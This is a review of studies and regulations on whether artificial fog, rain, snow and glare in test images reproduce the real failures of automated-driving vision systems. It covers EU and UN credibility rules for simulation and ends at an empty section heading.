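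To find out why the lidar system failed, Lambertenghi and colleagues gave its planner the true positions of the obstacles. The system then completed all eight runs in both simulation and reality. The real failures therefore came from perception, which the simulation had made too easy. Mixed reality reproduced the number of failures and where the car hit an obstacle, although the car left its lane at slightly different points.

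The study has few runs, and each set repeats the same scenario. If the lidar system had the same failure rate in simulation and reality, a split as uneven as 0 of 8 and 4 of 8 would occur by chance about 8 percent of the time. The car was also small, and the simulator's graphics were not fully photorealistic, which may have widened the gap.

The success of mixed reality may not show that adding fog or glare to real recordings works better than rendering the whole scene. In the unfamiliar room, the camera system probably failed because of the background, which was real in the mixed images too, whereas in artificial fog or glare the computer adds the part that causes the failure.

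## Do systems fail in artificial fog, rain and snow as they do in real weather?

The most direct test is to build the same street scene with real objects and in a simulator, then run the same vision system on both. Reway, Hoffmann and colleagues (2020) did this for day, night, fog and rain in *Test Method for Measuring the Simulation-to-Reality Gap of Camera-based Object Detection Algorithms*. They set up a traffic scene on a proving ground, reproduced it in two simulators and ran an object detector already in series production on the videos. If the detector does badly in only one of the simulators, that simulator is probably the cause.

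### One scene, built twice

In a companion study, *Validity Analysis of Simulation-based Testing concerning Free-space Detection in Autonomous Driving* (2020), Reway, Drechsler and colleagues measured the gap for free-space detection, in which a system marks the part of the picture where the car can drive. They set up the real scene in a hall in Ingolstadt, Germany. The test car stood in a marked lane behind a dummy cyclist, with a soft replica of an oncoming car in the other lane. They lit the hall to 470 lux for day, about the brightness of an office, and to 13 lux for night. For fog, they filled it with mist until visibility was 20 metres. They then rebuilt the scene in the simulator CarMaker, with a virtual camera in the same position.

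For each condition, the team calculated the share of the free area that the system marked as free and the share of the occupied area that it marked as occupied. The table shows the difference between simulation and reality as a percentage of the real value.

| Condition | Free area | Occupied area |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 5.9% | 4.1% |
| Night | 8.6% | 3.7% |
| Fog | 335% | 0.6% |

Reway and colleagues consider the simulation valid by day and at night, but in their example frames the system detected the cyclist less well in simulation than in reality. By day, it told the real dummy cyclist apart from the bicycle, but in the simulation it missed the cyclist and reported a nonexistent vehicle on the left kerb. At night, it detected the real dummy but missed the simulated cyclist altogether. Such errors hardly affect an average over all pixels, because a cyclist covers only a small part of the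 picture.

In fog, the system marked much less of the picture as free, both in the hall and in the simulator, so it got nearly all of the occupied area right in both. The error in the last column is therefore tiny, and a tester who used only that column would conclude fog was the best simulated of the three conditions.

The 335 percent error is hard to interpret. It implies that the system found 4.35 times as much of the free area in simulated fog as in real fog, because a shortfall could not exceed 100 percent of the real value. But the team attributes the error to frames in which the system found no free space in the simulation, which suggests that it found less there. The direction matters because tests in simulated fog miss real failures if the fog is too easy and produce failures that would not occur in real fog if it is too hard.

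The simulated fog probably also differed in density from the real fog. According to the team, the simulator's fog model lacked the physical parameters that define real fog, so they could not simply set it to a visibility of 20 metres. The large error may therefore come from the wrong fog density rather than from the way the simulator computes fog.

In *The validation of simulation for testing deep learning-based object recognition* (2024), Fokkinga, te Hofsté and colleagues at TNO, a Dutch research organisation, compared real and simulated images of traffic. They used videos from a fixed camera at a junction in Eindhoven, recorded in dry and rainy weather, by day and at night. They rebuilt the junction in a game engine from aerial photographs and a public 3D map of buildings, then placed cars and trucks at random along the lanes. To simulate rain, they changed how the ground reflects light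 until the reflections resembled those in the videos. They labelled 60 real frames from each of four videos and generated 1,000 simulated frames for each video.

Random traffic makes it easy to produce many images, but it prevents a vehicle-by-vehicle comparison, so only average scores can be compared. According to the formula in the paper, the team's main score is the share of the detector's reports that were correct, averaged over cars, trucks and buses. Missing a vehicle hidden by rain does not in itself lower this score, because a missed vehicle produces no report.

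Fokkinga and colleagues conclude that simulations can approximate real performance, but that it is still hard to judge whether a simulation represents reality. The first conclusion has limited support for bad weather because their recordings include no rainstorms or heavy fog. They tested a small version of the detector as well as a large one because they expected mild conditions to have little effect on the large one. They also used KITTI and its rendered copy, Virtual KITTI 2, but left out the copy's artificial weather because KITTI has no real images to compare it with.

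An earlier comparison used much more data. It tested detectors on SHIFT, a rendered driving dataset with 2.5 million labelled frames that covers changes in weather, time of day and traffic, and on BDD100K, the large American set of real driving images. The detectors lost accuracy in a similar pattern on both, but they did best under overcast skies in the real images and under clear skies in the rendered ones. One possible reason is that the renderer made the sun's glare and hard shadows too mild. The two datasets also show different streets, so the comparison cannot confirm this explanation.

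### Six kinds of artificial rain

Chen, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *A Comparative Study on the Machine Vision Realism of Rainfall Simulation Methods*, used natural rain as their reference. They took 1,950 photographs in dry weather and in light, moderate and heavy rain, and measured the rain's intensity with a gauge. They compared these photographs with images from two test sites with rain machines, three driving simulators and one generative model. In the images for the object detector, a pedestrian stood 20 metres ahead, sometimes with an umbrella or a bicycle.

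To measure how much detail the rain removed, they took the difference in brightness between each pixel and the one two positions away, squared it and added up the results over the picture. A sharp picture has a high total, D. The damage is the share of the total that rain removes:

damage = (D_dry − D_rain) / D_dry

Damage in natural rain rose from light to moderate rain and then levelled off. The middle half of the photographs had damage of 25 to 54 percent in light rain, 45 to 71 percent in moderate rain and 41 to 73 percent in heavy rain. The team checked whether each artificial method's average damage fell within these ranges and whether it rose from light to moderate and from light to heavy rain. They did a similar range check for changes in the detector's confidence that the pedestrian was a person.

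| Method | Damage in the real range (of 3 levels) | Rises as in real rain (of 2) | Confidence change in the real range (of 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rain site A | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rain site B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Simulator A | 3 | 1 | 2 |
| Simulator B | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Simulator C | 0 | 2 | 1 |
| Generative model | 0 | 1 | 2 |

No method matched natural rain on every measure. Simulator A came closest, and the machines at site A came last, although they used real water. At that site, the picture lost less detail as the rain got heavier. Chen and colleagues rank simulators first, rain sites second and the generative model third, but the three simulators differ so much that choosing different ones could have changed the order.

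The range check is strict because it accepts only the middle half of the values from photographs of natural rain, so a real rain scene could easily fail it too. At the moderate level, all six methods failed on confidence, but the real range for that level came from only seven scenes, which may have been unusual.

The damage measure also picks up differences between scenes. The team could not photograph the same places at every rain level, so they compared each rainy photograph with an average over many dry scenes. A rainy picture of a plain wall therefore counts as badly damaged even if the rain removed no detail. Sharp streaks lower the measured damage, because they add differences between pixels and make a picture seem more detailed.

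The detector never missed the pedestrian, in natural or artificial rain. The rain was too light and the pedestrian too close to compare failures. "Heavy" rain in this study starts at 4 mm/h, which is less than the lightest rain that Tremblay and colleagues rendered. By their haze formula, 98 percent of a pedestrian's light gets through 20 metres of such rain. The study can show which method changes a picture by a realistic amount, but not which one makes a detector fail when it would in real rain.

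### How real is the rain in a test hall?

The poor result for the rain sites matters beyond that study because testers often judge computed images against rain machines and fog chambers, treating these as the real condition. But the nominal intensity on a rain machine's control panel can be far from the actual intensity of the rain.

*From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* reports rain measurements that ROADVIEW, a European research project, made at two well-known facilities. One is PAVIN, a French fog and rain platform. The other is the outdoor rain field of CARISSMA in Ingolstadt, the centre that also owns the hall in the free-space study.

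| Facility | Set (mm/h) | Measured (mm/h) | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| CARISSMA | 10 | 8.7 | −13% |
| CARISSMA | 25 | 17.4 | −30% |
| CARISSMA | 50 | 31.2 | −38% |
| PAVIN | 17 | 19 | +12% |
| PAVIN | 50 | 39 | −22% |
| PAVIN | 101 | 83 | −18% |
| PAVIN | 175 | 139 | −21% |

When a tester sets the CARISSMA field to 50 mm/h, 31.2 mm/h of rain actually falls. Rain rendered at 50 mm/h for comparison has 37 percent more extinction than that, by the haze formula. If the detector then does worse on the rendered images, the tester may blame the renderer for an error in the CARISSMA field.

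Rain also varies from place to place within a facility. The 2026 study measured it at 45 points in an area of 2.4 by 7.2 metres, with the machine set to drizzle throughout. Averages along lines parallel to the lane ranged from 6.4 to 15.8 mm/h. A car that moved sideways by a metre or two could therefore meet rain more than twice as heavy.

Artificial rain may have the right intensity but the wrong drop sizes and speeds. In natural rain, larger drops fall faster. The instrument in this study, which sorts drops into 32 sizes and 32 speeds, recorded large numbers of small, slow drops at many points under the nozzles, with little relation between size and speed. Drop speed affects camera images because the rain rate is the amount of water in the air multiplied by the speed at which it falls. If all drops fell at half their natural speed, the same rain rate would require twice as many in the air.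 The haze would be twice as thick and the streaks half as long.

To find out what natural rain a machine can stand in for, the team compares the grid at each point along a test path with natural rain of about the same intensity. The natural samples come from a year of measurements in Zhengzhou, China. Each point receives a realism score r, which is higher the more alike the two grids are, and the path receives an equivalent intensity:

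R_eq = Σ r_i R_i / Σ r_i

where R_i is the intensity at point i. For example, if three points have 6, 10 and 14 mm/h and realism scores of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.5, the plain average is 10 mm/h, but the equivalent intensity is 11 mm/h, because the unrealistic point counts for less.

The team then estimates a margin of error from how much the intensity varies along the path. They widen it if the drops are unrealistic, and again if a lidar aimed at a dummy 20 metres away does not respond as it did in natural rain. They recommend two paths, one equivalent to 11.5 ± 0.3 mm/h and the other to 8.3 ± 0.3 mm/h. These margins apply only to the average intensity. On the first path, the local intensity typically varies by about 1.9 mm/h. The two paths have realism scores of only 0.43 and 0.46, where 1 would be a perfect match.

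The method is clearly better than quoting the machine's setting, but camera testers cannot assume that its results apply to cameras. The team chose lidar for the final check partly because lighting, exposure and background affect camera measurements more. Artificial rain that weakens a laser's reflection as much as real rain does may still produce unrealistic haze or streaks in a photograph. The study also covers only one facility at one setting, and its natural rain samples stop at 20 mm/h, well below the settings that many rain machines offer.

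Changing the nozzles to produce heavier rain can also distort a series of tests at increasing severity. The paper describes a lidar experiment in which a target returned fewer points at medium to high intensities but regained some of them at 120 mm/h. The experimenters attributed this to a different nozzle arrangement, which changed the size of the drops and where they fell. A simulation in which visibility worsened steadily would have disagreed with these results but been closer to natural rain.

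Chambers also limit the scenes that can be tested. Tremblay and colleagues point out that one weather-chamber dataset contains only four common scenarios. We can infer little about a crowded street from agreement between a chamber and a simulator in a few scenes.

### When "rain" means two different hazards

Recordings from ordinary roads avoid the problems of rain machines, but it can be unclear which hazard they contain. Tremblay and colleagues tested vision systems on computed rain and on real rainy photographs from the driving dataset nuScenes. They checked the dataset's weather labels against historical weather records for the same place and time and kept only images where the two agreed.

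In real rain, a network that labels every pixel scored 18.7 percent, compared with 40.8 percent in clear weather. This test covers only 25 images per condition because the team had to label them by hand. For a network that estimates distances, the error rose from 2.96 to 3.53 percent. An object detector lost about half of its mean average precision, although the paper gives two conflicting pairs of numbers. The text and one table report a fall from 32.53 to 16.30 percent, while another table reports a fall from 24.70 to 11.09 percent.

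The table below sets these losses beside those in computed haze and streaks. It uses the first pair of detection scores.

| Task | Real rain | Computed heavy rain |
|---|---|---|
| Object detection, score | −50% | −41% at 200 mm/h |
| Labelling every pixel, score | −54% | about −60% or worse |
| Distance estimation, error | +19% | about +200% at 200 mm/h |

Real and computed rain caused similar losses in the first two rows, but in the third, real rain raised the distance error by a fifth while computed rain tripled it. This is likely because the real photographs show dark skies and drops on the lens, while the computed images show haze and streaks. The similar losses in the first two rows may therefore be a coincidence, especially as the pixel-labelling networks were run on images of different cities in real and computed rain.

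Images from the team's learned method, which reproduce the gloom and blur of the nuScenes photographs, support this explanation. They reduced the detector's score about as much as computed rain of 100 mm/h did, but they hardly affected distance estimation. This is closer to the pattern in the real photographs. When the team added computed streaks and haze to these images, the distance error at each rain rate was 80 to 100 percent worse than with streaks and haze alone.

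The real losses are uncertain too. The 609 rainy test images come from only 15 drives, in different places and at different times from the clear ones, so darker streets or unfamiliar traffic could explain part of the drop. Nobody measured how hard it was raining, so it is impossible to know which computed rain rate the photographs should match, even for the effects that both kinds of image might share.

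### Fog that convinces people

*A Data Efficiency Study of Synthetic Fog for Object Detection* examines both how realistic artificial fog images look to people and how useful they are for training detectors. The study compared its fog program, Clear2Fog, which estimates distances from a single photograph, with Multifog KITTI, an older set of foggy street images. For each of 20 clear photographs, 22 people saw the two foggy versions side by side, at the same visibility, and chose the more realistic one. They chose Clear2Fog in 92.95 percent of the 440 judgements. They did not see photographs of real fog, so the result shows only which version better matches people's idea of fog.

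Detectors trained on varied Clear2Fog images and on Multifog fog performed about equally well in real fog. The researchers trained each detector on one kind of artificial fog, then on real fog, and tested it on other photographs of real fog. They repeated each run three times. The average score was 0.272 with Clear2Fog and 0.279 with Multifog, a smaller difference than that between repeated runs. A detector trained without artificial fog scored 0.255.

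This experiment tested only some of the differences that people had responded to in the survey. The researchers gave both programs the same distance estimates, so the images differed mainly in the colour and brightness of the fog. In the survey, the distance estimates had also differed, and people may have rejected the older images because distant buildings and sky stayed too clear. That error might affect a detector even if a blue tint does not.

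The clearest result is that training on artificial fog alone did not help detectors in real fog. Three detectors were each trained on about 270,000 street images. In real fog, the one trained on clear-weather images scored highest, at 0.065, compared with 0.063 for the one trained on artificial fog of a single density and 0.059 for the one trained on several densities. The same comparison with KITTI and Multifog KITTI gave 0.060 for both.

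All of these scores are very low. The detector trained on a single fog density scored 0.319 on artificial fog and lost four fifths of that score on real fog. However, the real photographs also come from a different part of the world and a different camera, and the test included no clear-weather images from that camera, so most of the loss may have nothing to do with fog.

Artificial fog helped more as preparation for training on real fog, but the gains were small and depended on the settings. In the main experiment, this preparation made detectors worse at the standard learning rate, which controls how much each batch of images changes the network. At ten times that rate, the best detector, prepared with the older Multifog images, beat the one trained only on real fog by 0.0117. Clear2Fog images added at most 0.0057. The researchers compared learning rates on the test images, which tends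 to make the best rate look better than it is. In the separate experiment with equal distance estimates, the largest gain was 0.023, again with Multifog.

### Why better training is only indirect evidence

These results do not settle whether artificial fog is good enough for testing. A test image is useful if a finished network fails on it as it would on a real image, and an image can help train a network without meeting that standard.

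A larger training gain does not necessarily mean that artificial images reproduce a hazard better. Tremblay and colleagues trained their detector further on artificial rain and retested it on the real nuScenes photographs, in which no falling rain is visible. Computed streaks and haze still raised its score from 16.3 to 19.7 percent, while the learned images, with their wet streets and gloomy skies, raised it only to 18.1 percent. The team plausibly suggests that the streaks forced the network to rely on sturdier features, which also helped against other disturbances.

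Artificial images can also be poor for training but good for testing. Suppose every artificial foggy image contains a faint edge around each car, left by errors in the distance estimates. A network trained on these images may learn to find cars by that edge and do badly in real fog, where the edge is missing. An already trained network that never learned to use the edge might still miss the same cars in artificial and real fog, because both remove the contrast it relies on.

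A direct test would run the same unchanged detector in artificial and real weather. The fog study comes close, because it tested its clear-weather detector on both artificial and real fog. But the two sets of images came from different streets and cameras, so a difference in scores could come from those rather than from the fog.

### Tuning the effect until the score matches

Another approach is to reproduce only the loss of performance, without simulating realistic weather. Fursa, Fandi and colleagues (2021), in *Worsening Perception*, did this for a driverless racing car that follows a track marked by cones. They wanted to test the software that comes after the object detector, such as the program that maps the track. This software receives the positions of the cones rather than the picture, so they argue that the picture need not look real.

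The researchers first measured the detector's mean average precision under real conditions. They sprayed water on the lens, and five people sorted the recordings by how badly the drops obscured the view. They also recorded the track as the light faded on a winter's day.

| Severity | Drops on the lens | Fading light |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.793 | 0.793 |
| 1 | 0.796 | 0.639 |
| 2 | 0.763 | 0.273 |
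| 3 | 0.730 | 0.043 |
| 4 | 0.587 | 0.010 |

The first and last recordings in fading light were only 20 minutes apart. A program imitates the drops by drawing semi-transparent circles at random positions on a clear image, with a single setting between 0 and 1 controlling their strength. It imitates fading light by darkening the whole image. The team raised each setting step by step and noted where the score on artificial images reached the score on real ones. The program takes at most 8 milliseconds per image, so it can run while the car is driving.

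If a tester adjusts the circles until the detector scores 0.587, that score is no evidence that the circles resemble drops. Almost any disturbance could be adjusted to give the same result. The team's own darkening effect lowers the score smoothly from 0.793 to nearly zero, so some degree of darkness also gives 0.587, although a darkened image does not look like one taken through a wet lens.

The detector scored only 0.715 on simulated images without any drops, partly because it had been trained only on real images. It scored higher, 0.730, on real images taken through a lens with moderate drops. A tester therefore couldn't match that real score by adding simulated drops, which would be expected to lower the simulated score further. Comparing how far each score falls from its drop-free level avoids this problem, but the method is still circular.

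The match becomes informative if the tester fixes the setting with one set of data and then predicts another. For example, the tester could choose the strength of the circles with one detector, then predict how a second detector will score on the same real recordings or which cones it will miss. Fursa and colleagues found that their artificial drops lowered the score at about the same rate on real and simulated images. The effect was therefore consistent across two kinds of background, but the comparison did not include real drops.

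The average score is not enough even for testing the mapping software, because the order of the errors matters. A real drop stays in place for a while and hides the same part of the view in successive frames. If the program places the circles afresh in each frame, a cone missed in one frame will probably be detected in the next. With a 40 percent chance of missing a cone in any frame, the chance of missing it five times in a row is only about 1 percent. The software could therefore build a complete map despite the artificial drops but leave a gap in the track where a real drop hides the cones.

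### Snow needs its own comparison

None of the comparisons above includes snow, which Fursa and colleagues list as future work. Results for fog and rain do not apply to snow, because snow also covers the ground and hides lane markings. A program that accurately simulates only the falling flakes may therefore fail to reproduce the main cause of a real failure.

Snow cover also affects the camera's exposure. Fresh snow reflects most of the light that hits it, while dry asphalt reflects about a tenth. When snow covers the road, automatic exposure reduces the light the sensor collects, so a pedestrian in a dark coat comes out darker and noisier. If a program paints the road white in a finished summer photograph, the pedestrian keeps the original brightness and noise, and may be easier to detect than in real snow.

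A fair comparison would therefore test falling snow and lying snow separately. As with fog, a tester could start with ACDC's paired images, add computed snow to the clear view, and check whether a detector misses the same traffic signs as in the real snow image. Snow sticking to a real sign would have to count as a separate hazard. Without a recorded snowfall rate or snow depth, the test could not show how severe the snow must be before the detector starts to miss signs.

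## Do regulators and standards accept artificial images as safety evidence?

European and UN rules accept simulated tests as part of the evidence that a vehicle is safe, provided the manufacturer shows that the simulation is good enough for its purpose. The manufacturer chooses and produces most of the evidence, so the approval authority, the public body that decides whether a type of vehicle may be sold, has to judge the tests as well as their results. The EU rules mention camera and weather models but set no standard for artificial fog, rain or glare.

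### A weakness is easier to show than safety

If a detector misses a pedestrian in an image with computed fog, the manufacturer can place a dummy at the same distance in real fog. If the detector misses the dummy too, the weakness is real, however crude the computed fog was. If it detects the dummy, the image raised a false alarm and the manufacturer has lost some time on a test track.

No single test image can confirm that a detector is safe in fog. If the detector finds the pedestrian in each of 3,000 independent artificial images, the tester can be 95 percent confident that it misses the pedestrian in fewer than 1 in 1,000 images of that kind. But if simulated fog reproduces only a tenth of the failures seen in real fog, the miss rate in real fog could be as high as 1 in 100, and the 3,000 images would not reveal it. An authority that receives such a result therefore mainly needs to know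 how well the simulated fog matches real fog.

### What the EU regulation allows

*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) governs the approval of automated driving systems in fully automated vehicles, such as shuttles that operate in a fixed area and cars that park themselves. It covers visual hazards. Its definition of critical scenarios includes heavy rain and low sun that dazzles cameras, and its definition of operational safety includes missed detections and disturbances such as fog.

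Approval tests can take place in simulation, on a track and on the road, but simulation alone is not enough. The authority must also conduct or witness a minimum set of track and road tests, where they apply to the vehicle. In one, a pedestrian dummy crosses the lane at 5 km/h. These tests vary the targets, speeds and road layouts, but none requires fog, rain or glare. The regulation separately requires proof that the perception system works adequately in adverse environmental conditions. It does not specify how much of that proof must come from real weather, so artificial images could be used.

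A manufacturer that uses simulation must pass a credibility assessment, a documented check that the simulation toolchain is good enough for a stated use. The regulation lists camera and weather models among the parts the manufacturer may validate, and detection rate among the possible measures. It therefore covers simulated camera images but does not require them. A manufacturer could simulate only the positions and speeds of other road users and pass these directly to the planning software. This would test whether the car brakes in time for a pedestrian whose position it is given, but not whether it would detect that pedestrian on camera in fog.

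*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* amended the regulation in March 2026. It adds requirements for automated valet parking at up to 30 km/h, as a step towards approving such vehicles in unlimited numbers. Other fully automated vehicles remain under a small-series scheme, which limits them to 1,500 registrations per vehicle type a year. The amendment does not change the credibility assessment.

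### The UN rules adopted in June 2026

The UN began with non-binding guidelines that describe a New Assessment/Test Method, which combines virtual, track and road tests so that each makes up for the weaknesses of the others. GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2024), an entry in a database of vehicle rules, records a July 2024 proposal to turn the guidelines into binding provisions on the credibility of virtual testing.

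On 24 June 2026, the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, the UN body for vehicle rules, adopted a framework for automated driving systems. The forum held two votes on identical rules because two international agreements with different members are involved, according to The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars*.

UN Regulation No. 185 belongs to the 1958 agreement, whose members recognise one another's approvals. It is not yet in force. According to a United Nations (2026) notice dated 30 July, it will be considered adopted and take effect after six months unless more than a fifth of the members object in that time. That would be at the end of January 2027. The parallel text under the 1998 agreement is Global Technical Regulation No. 26 (Bennett Jones, *First Global Regulatory Framework For Autonomous Vehicles*, 2026). The 1998 agreement does not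 provide for mutual recognition, and each country has to bring the text into its own law.

Both texts are based on a safety case, which *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), by the law firm Sidley, describes as a structured, evidence-based argument that the vehicle is safe enough to market. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026), manufacturers have to support it with virtual, track and real-world tests. GlobalAutoRegs also records a co-chair of the drafting group telling the forum in March that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, the safety case and monitoring in service than on strict pass/fail tests.

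UN News (2026) reports that test environments, including virtual tools, must meet strict credibility criteria. If authorities also apply these criteria to physical facilities, a rain machine that delivers 31 mm/h at a setting of 50 would need correcting, just as a faulty rain simulation would. According to GlobalAutoRegs, an amendment to the global text proposed shortly before the vote added a requirement to document the scope of each simulation toolchain and identify its limitations. The authority's own confirmatory tests may also be virtual. The European Commission expects these virtual tests to stay within the toolchain's scope and capability, according to an explanation summarised by GlobalAutoRegs.

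These summaries describe duties for the whole toolchain and do not single out camera images. A manufacturer that relies on artificial fog would have to state where the fog stops being reliable, but the summaries mention no minimum accuracy. Some details are still under discussion. GlobalAutoRegs' *Introduction of Virtual Testing* describes a May 2026 workshop on virtual testing across UN vehicle rules, which left uncertainties, safety margins and levels of credibility to be agreed. The working group on automated driving next meets in December 2026, and GlobalAutoRegs lists safety of the intended functionality and end-to-end systems among its topics. End-to-end systems turn sensor data directly into driving decisions, so a manufacturer cannot test them by supplying a list of objects instead of an image.

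Driver-assistance systems, in which the driver remains responsible, have separate rules. UN Regulation No. 171, as published on EUR-Lex, has one annex on physical tests and another on the credibility of virtual toolchains.

### Britain, the United States and China

Britain backed the June vote. During the drafting, Switzerland asked whether certain powers of approval authorities would also apply to authorities in countries that receive a vehicle approved elsewhere. The British representative answered that the paragraph concerned only the authority that grants the approval. Under the 1958 agreement, once a vehicle is approved, manufacturers can sell it in the other member countries without further checks. So if the first authority accepts a poor fog simulation, the others may have little chance to correct the mistake before the vehicle reaches their roads.

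The United States belongs only to the 1998 agreement and voted for the global text. In January, NHTSA had asked for public comments on whether the draft was technically feasible, compatible with American standards and good for safety. NHTSA's *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026) explains that members are expected to start incorporating all or part of an adopted text into national rules, and must notify the forum if they cannot. The vote therefore did not change what an American manufacturer has to prove. NHTSA also asked Tesla for detection distances at stated fog densities, a request more specific about visual hazards than anything in the January notice.

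China also voted for the global regulation. Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026) reports that mandatory national standards will add more detailed requirements for Level 3 systems, which can ask a driver to take over, and Level 4 systems, which need no driver within their design domain. 王's German-language report from China, *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* (2026), says the standard has been drafted and is awaiting approval. It will include standardised test scenarios based on the UN's combination of virtual, track and road tests.

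In the UN session reports reproduced by GlobalAutoRegs, no British, American or Chinese statement deals with simulated camera images. The table summarises the position in early October 2026.

| Rule | Status | Simulated camera images |
|---|---|---|
| EU Regulation 2022/1426 | in force, amended March 2026 | covered if used, not required |
| UN Regulation No. 185 | expected in force at the end of January 2027 | not singled out in the summaries |
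| UN Global Technical Regulation No. 26 | adopted, needs national legislation | not singled out in the summaries |
| Chinese national standard | drafted, awaiting approval | reports mention test scenarios, not images |

### A fog test goes through the credibility assessment

The EU regulation describes the credibility assessment in the most detail. In an invented example of such an assessment, a manufacturer wants to run a driverless shuttle by day in fog with a meteorological optical range of at least 100 metres. Its engineers add fog to clear photographs with the simple fog equation and count how many pedestrians within 50 metres the detector finds.

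The first step is to state the toolchain's intended use. Finding the fog density at which a detector begins to miss pedestrians is a modest use, because a track test can check the answer. Showing that the detector misses fewer than 1 pedestrian in 1,000 requires much more accuracy. The regulation also requires considering how seriously an error could affect people and how strongly the simulated results influence the driving system. A wrong result about pedestrian detection could lead to a death, so the toolchain should go through the full assessment.

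Next, the engineers list their assumptions and state how each one limits the results. The fog equation assumes even daylight and uniform fog, so the results do not cover night driving near street lamps or a shuttle entering a fog bank. They also do not cover condensation on the lens, which the clear photographs lack. Unless the program restores the missing sensor noise, the artificial fog may also be an easier test than real fog. The engineers must also document the data behind the simulation, such as where the distance to each pixel came from and how they chose the airlight.

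Verification checks that the program computes its equation correctly, whether or not the equation suits real fog. One test uses a case with a known answer. For example, a grey board 50 metres away in fog with an optical range of 100 metres must keep 22 percent of its contrast with the airlight. The engineers also estimate rounding errors. If a pedestrian differs from the background by only 3 of the 255 brightness levels, rounding both values to the nearest level can change that difference by up to a third.

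Under the regulation, verification includes sensitivity analysis, in which engineers vary one input at a time and observe how much the result changes. For a pedestrian 50 metres away, a distance estimate that is 10 percent too large reduces the calculated light that gets through the fog by about a seventh at an optical range of 100 metres and by about a quarter at 50 metres. Distance estimates therefore have to be more accurate in dense fog than in light fog.

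To validate the simulation, the engineers photograph pedestrians in natural fog beside an instrument that measures visibility, then photograph the same people in the same places in clear air. They add simulated fog of the measured density to the clear photographs and run the unchanged detector on both the real-fog and simulated-fog images. The manufacturer decides how large a difference in the detector's results is acceptable but has to justify that limit for the purpose of the test.

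The regulation allows a detection rate as a measure and does not require an object-by-object comparison. An authority would have to request that comparison to find out whether artificial fog reproduces real failures, along with proof that the labels still match what each image shows.

The next step is to estimate the uncertainty. If the visibility measurement may be wrong by 10 percent and the distances by 5 percent, and these errors are independent, the exponent in the fog equation may be wrong by about 11 percent. Between 19 and 26 percent of a pedestrian's light may then get through, rather than 22. At 26 percent, the images are only as hard as fog with an optical range of about 113 metres. The regulation calls for safety margins that depend on the uncertainty, so a cautious manufacturer would use the test to support operation down to perhaps 115 metres rather than 100.

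That margin does not cover errors in the equation itself. The regulation suggests comparing different modelling approaches where possible, so the engineers could path-trace some of the scenes and see how often the detector's outputs change. Agreement would be reassuring but not conclusive, because both programs might use the same incorrect droplet sizes. The regulation also distinguishes variation that nobody can reduce, such as the patchiness of fog, from uncertainty that more knowledge would reduce, such as an unknown droplet size.

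Under configuration control, the manufacturer must store every software version used for certification and be able to trace each result to the version and settings that produced it. It must also be able to repeat a random simulation exactly, for example by storing the random numbers that generated the noise. Version records matter if the program that adds fog estimates distances with a neural network, because an update can change the distances and therefore the fog. The old validation then no longer applies to the new images.

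The manufacturer collects all this in a "simulation handbook", together with evidence that the people who validate and use the simulation are suitably trained. The authority assesses the documents and may run its own physical tests. The outcome is an envelope, the range of conditions in which the simulation may support the approval. If the engineers could find natural fog only with optical ranges between 150 and 400 metres, the measurements support an envelope that extends down only to 150 metres, which excludes the shuttle's claim about fog of 100 metres.

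### What the ISO standards add

ISO standards are voluntary unless a law or contract makes them binding, but the EU regulation takes its method for judging how critical a simulation is from ISO 26262, the standard for faults in vehicle electronics. It also mentions ISO 9001, on quality management, as a basis for showing that staff are competent.

Manufacturers following ISO 21448, the standard for safety of the intended functionality, identify triggering conditions, such as low sun, and show that the remaining risk is acceptable. Artificial images are well suited to finding possible triggering conditions, which don't have to be certain at that stage. If the system misses a pedestrian in simulated glare, engineers have a reason to test it in real glare. To show that the remaining risk is acceptable, they need to know how often the condition occurs on the road and how often it causes a failure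 there, and they cannot learn this from the images alone.

ISO 34502 concerns tests based on driving scenarios. *From Nominal Intensity to Equivalent Rainfall* explains that this standard and its companion, ISO 34503, require tests to specify environmental conditions as well as roads and traffic, with weather, visibility and road surface condition as key elements. An image-editing setting of "43 percent fog" would be a poor basis for specifying those conditions. The paper also reports that an ISO working group is developing test methods for sensors in bad weather, starting from a framework for lidar.

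ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers the safety of artificial intelligence in road vehicles and treats datasets as needing their own requirements, checks and maintenance. For a set of foggy test images, this would sensibly include recording which images are artificial, which program made them and which part of the design domain they represent. A standard can require such records without specifying how closely the artificial fog must match real fog.

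### Euro NCAP relies on tracks and road data

Euro NCAP, which publishes safety ratings for new cars, adds "robustness layers" to the standard track tests in its 2026 crash avoidance protocol. These variations are meant to show whether a system that does well under ideal conditions also works in more difficult ones. The perception layers include rain, fog, dirt, ice, darkness of 1 lux, and glare from the sun or headlights.

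Perez, Aparicio and colleagues explain in *Effect of the Robustness Layers Defined by Euro NCAP* that manufacturers often demonstrate the perception layers with data from public roads. Layers that concern the car's decisions, such as a target moving at a slightly different speed, generally require track tests. Road data avoids the question of whether artificial fog is realistic, but the manufacturer cannot control the hazard, as with any recording.

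Perez and colleagues tested the layers that a track can reproduce, using a production-grade camera and radar, with satellite positioning accurate to 2 centimetres. At night, the camera detected the target much less often and estimated its distance and speed less accurately, while the radar was hardly affected. This is direct evidence, without rendering, of how a visual hazard affects a real sensor, but it covers only one camera. The team did not test fog, rain or glare because the protocol relies on road data for those conditions.

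Even track tests are partly artificial, because they use dummies rather than real people and cars. Perez and colleagues therefore did not test changes in the targets' appearance. If a detector fails to detect a dummy in unusual colours, it may have missed it because the dummy doesn't look enough like a person, rather than because of the colours. The same ambiguity arises when a tester simulates a pedestrian in a dark coat.

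In the standard Euro NCAP tests, manufacturers predict how their car will perform at each combination of speed and impact position, and testers then check a random selection. This method would also suit artificial images. An authority could ask for detection distances predicted from artificial images over a range of fog densities, then check a few of them in real fog. The manufacturer could not tune the simulation to the checked cases because it would not know them in advance.

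### Rare hazards and extrapolation

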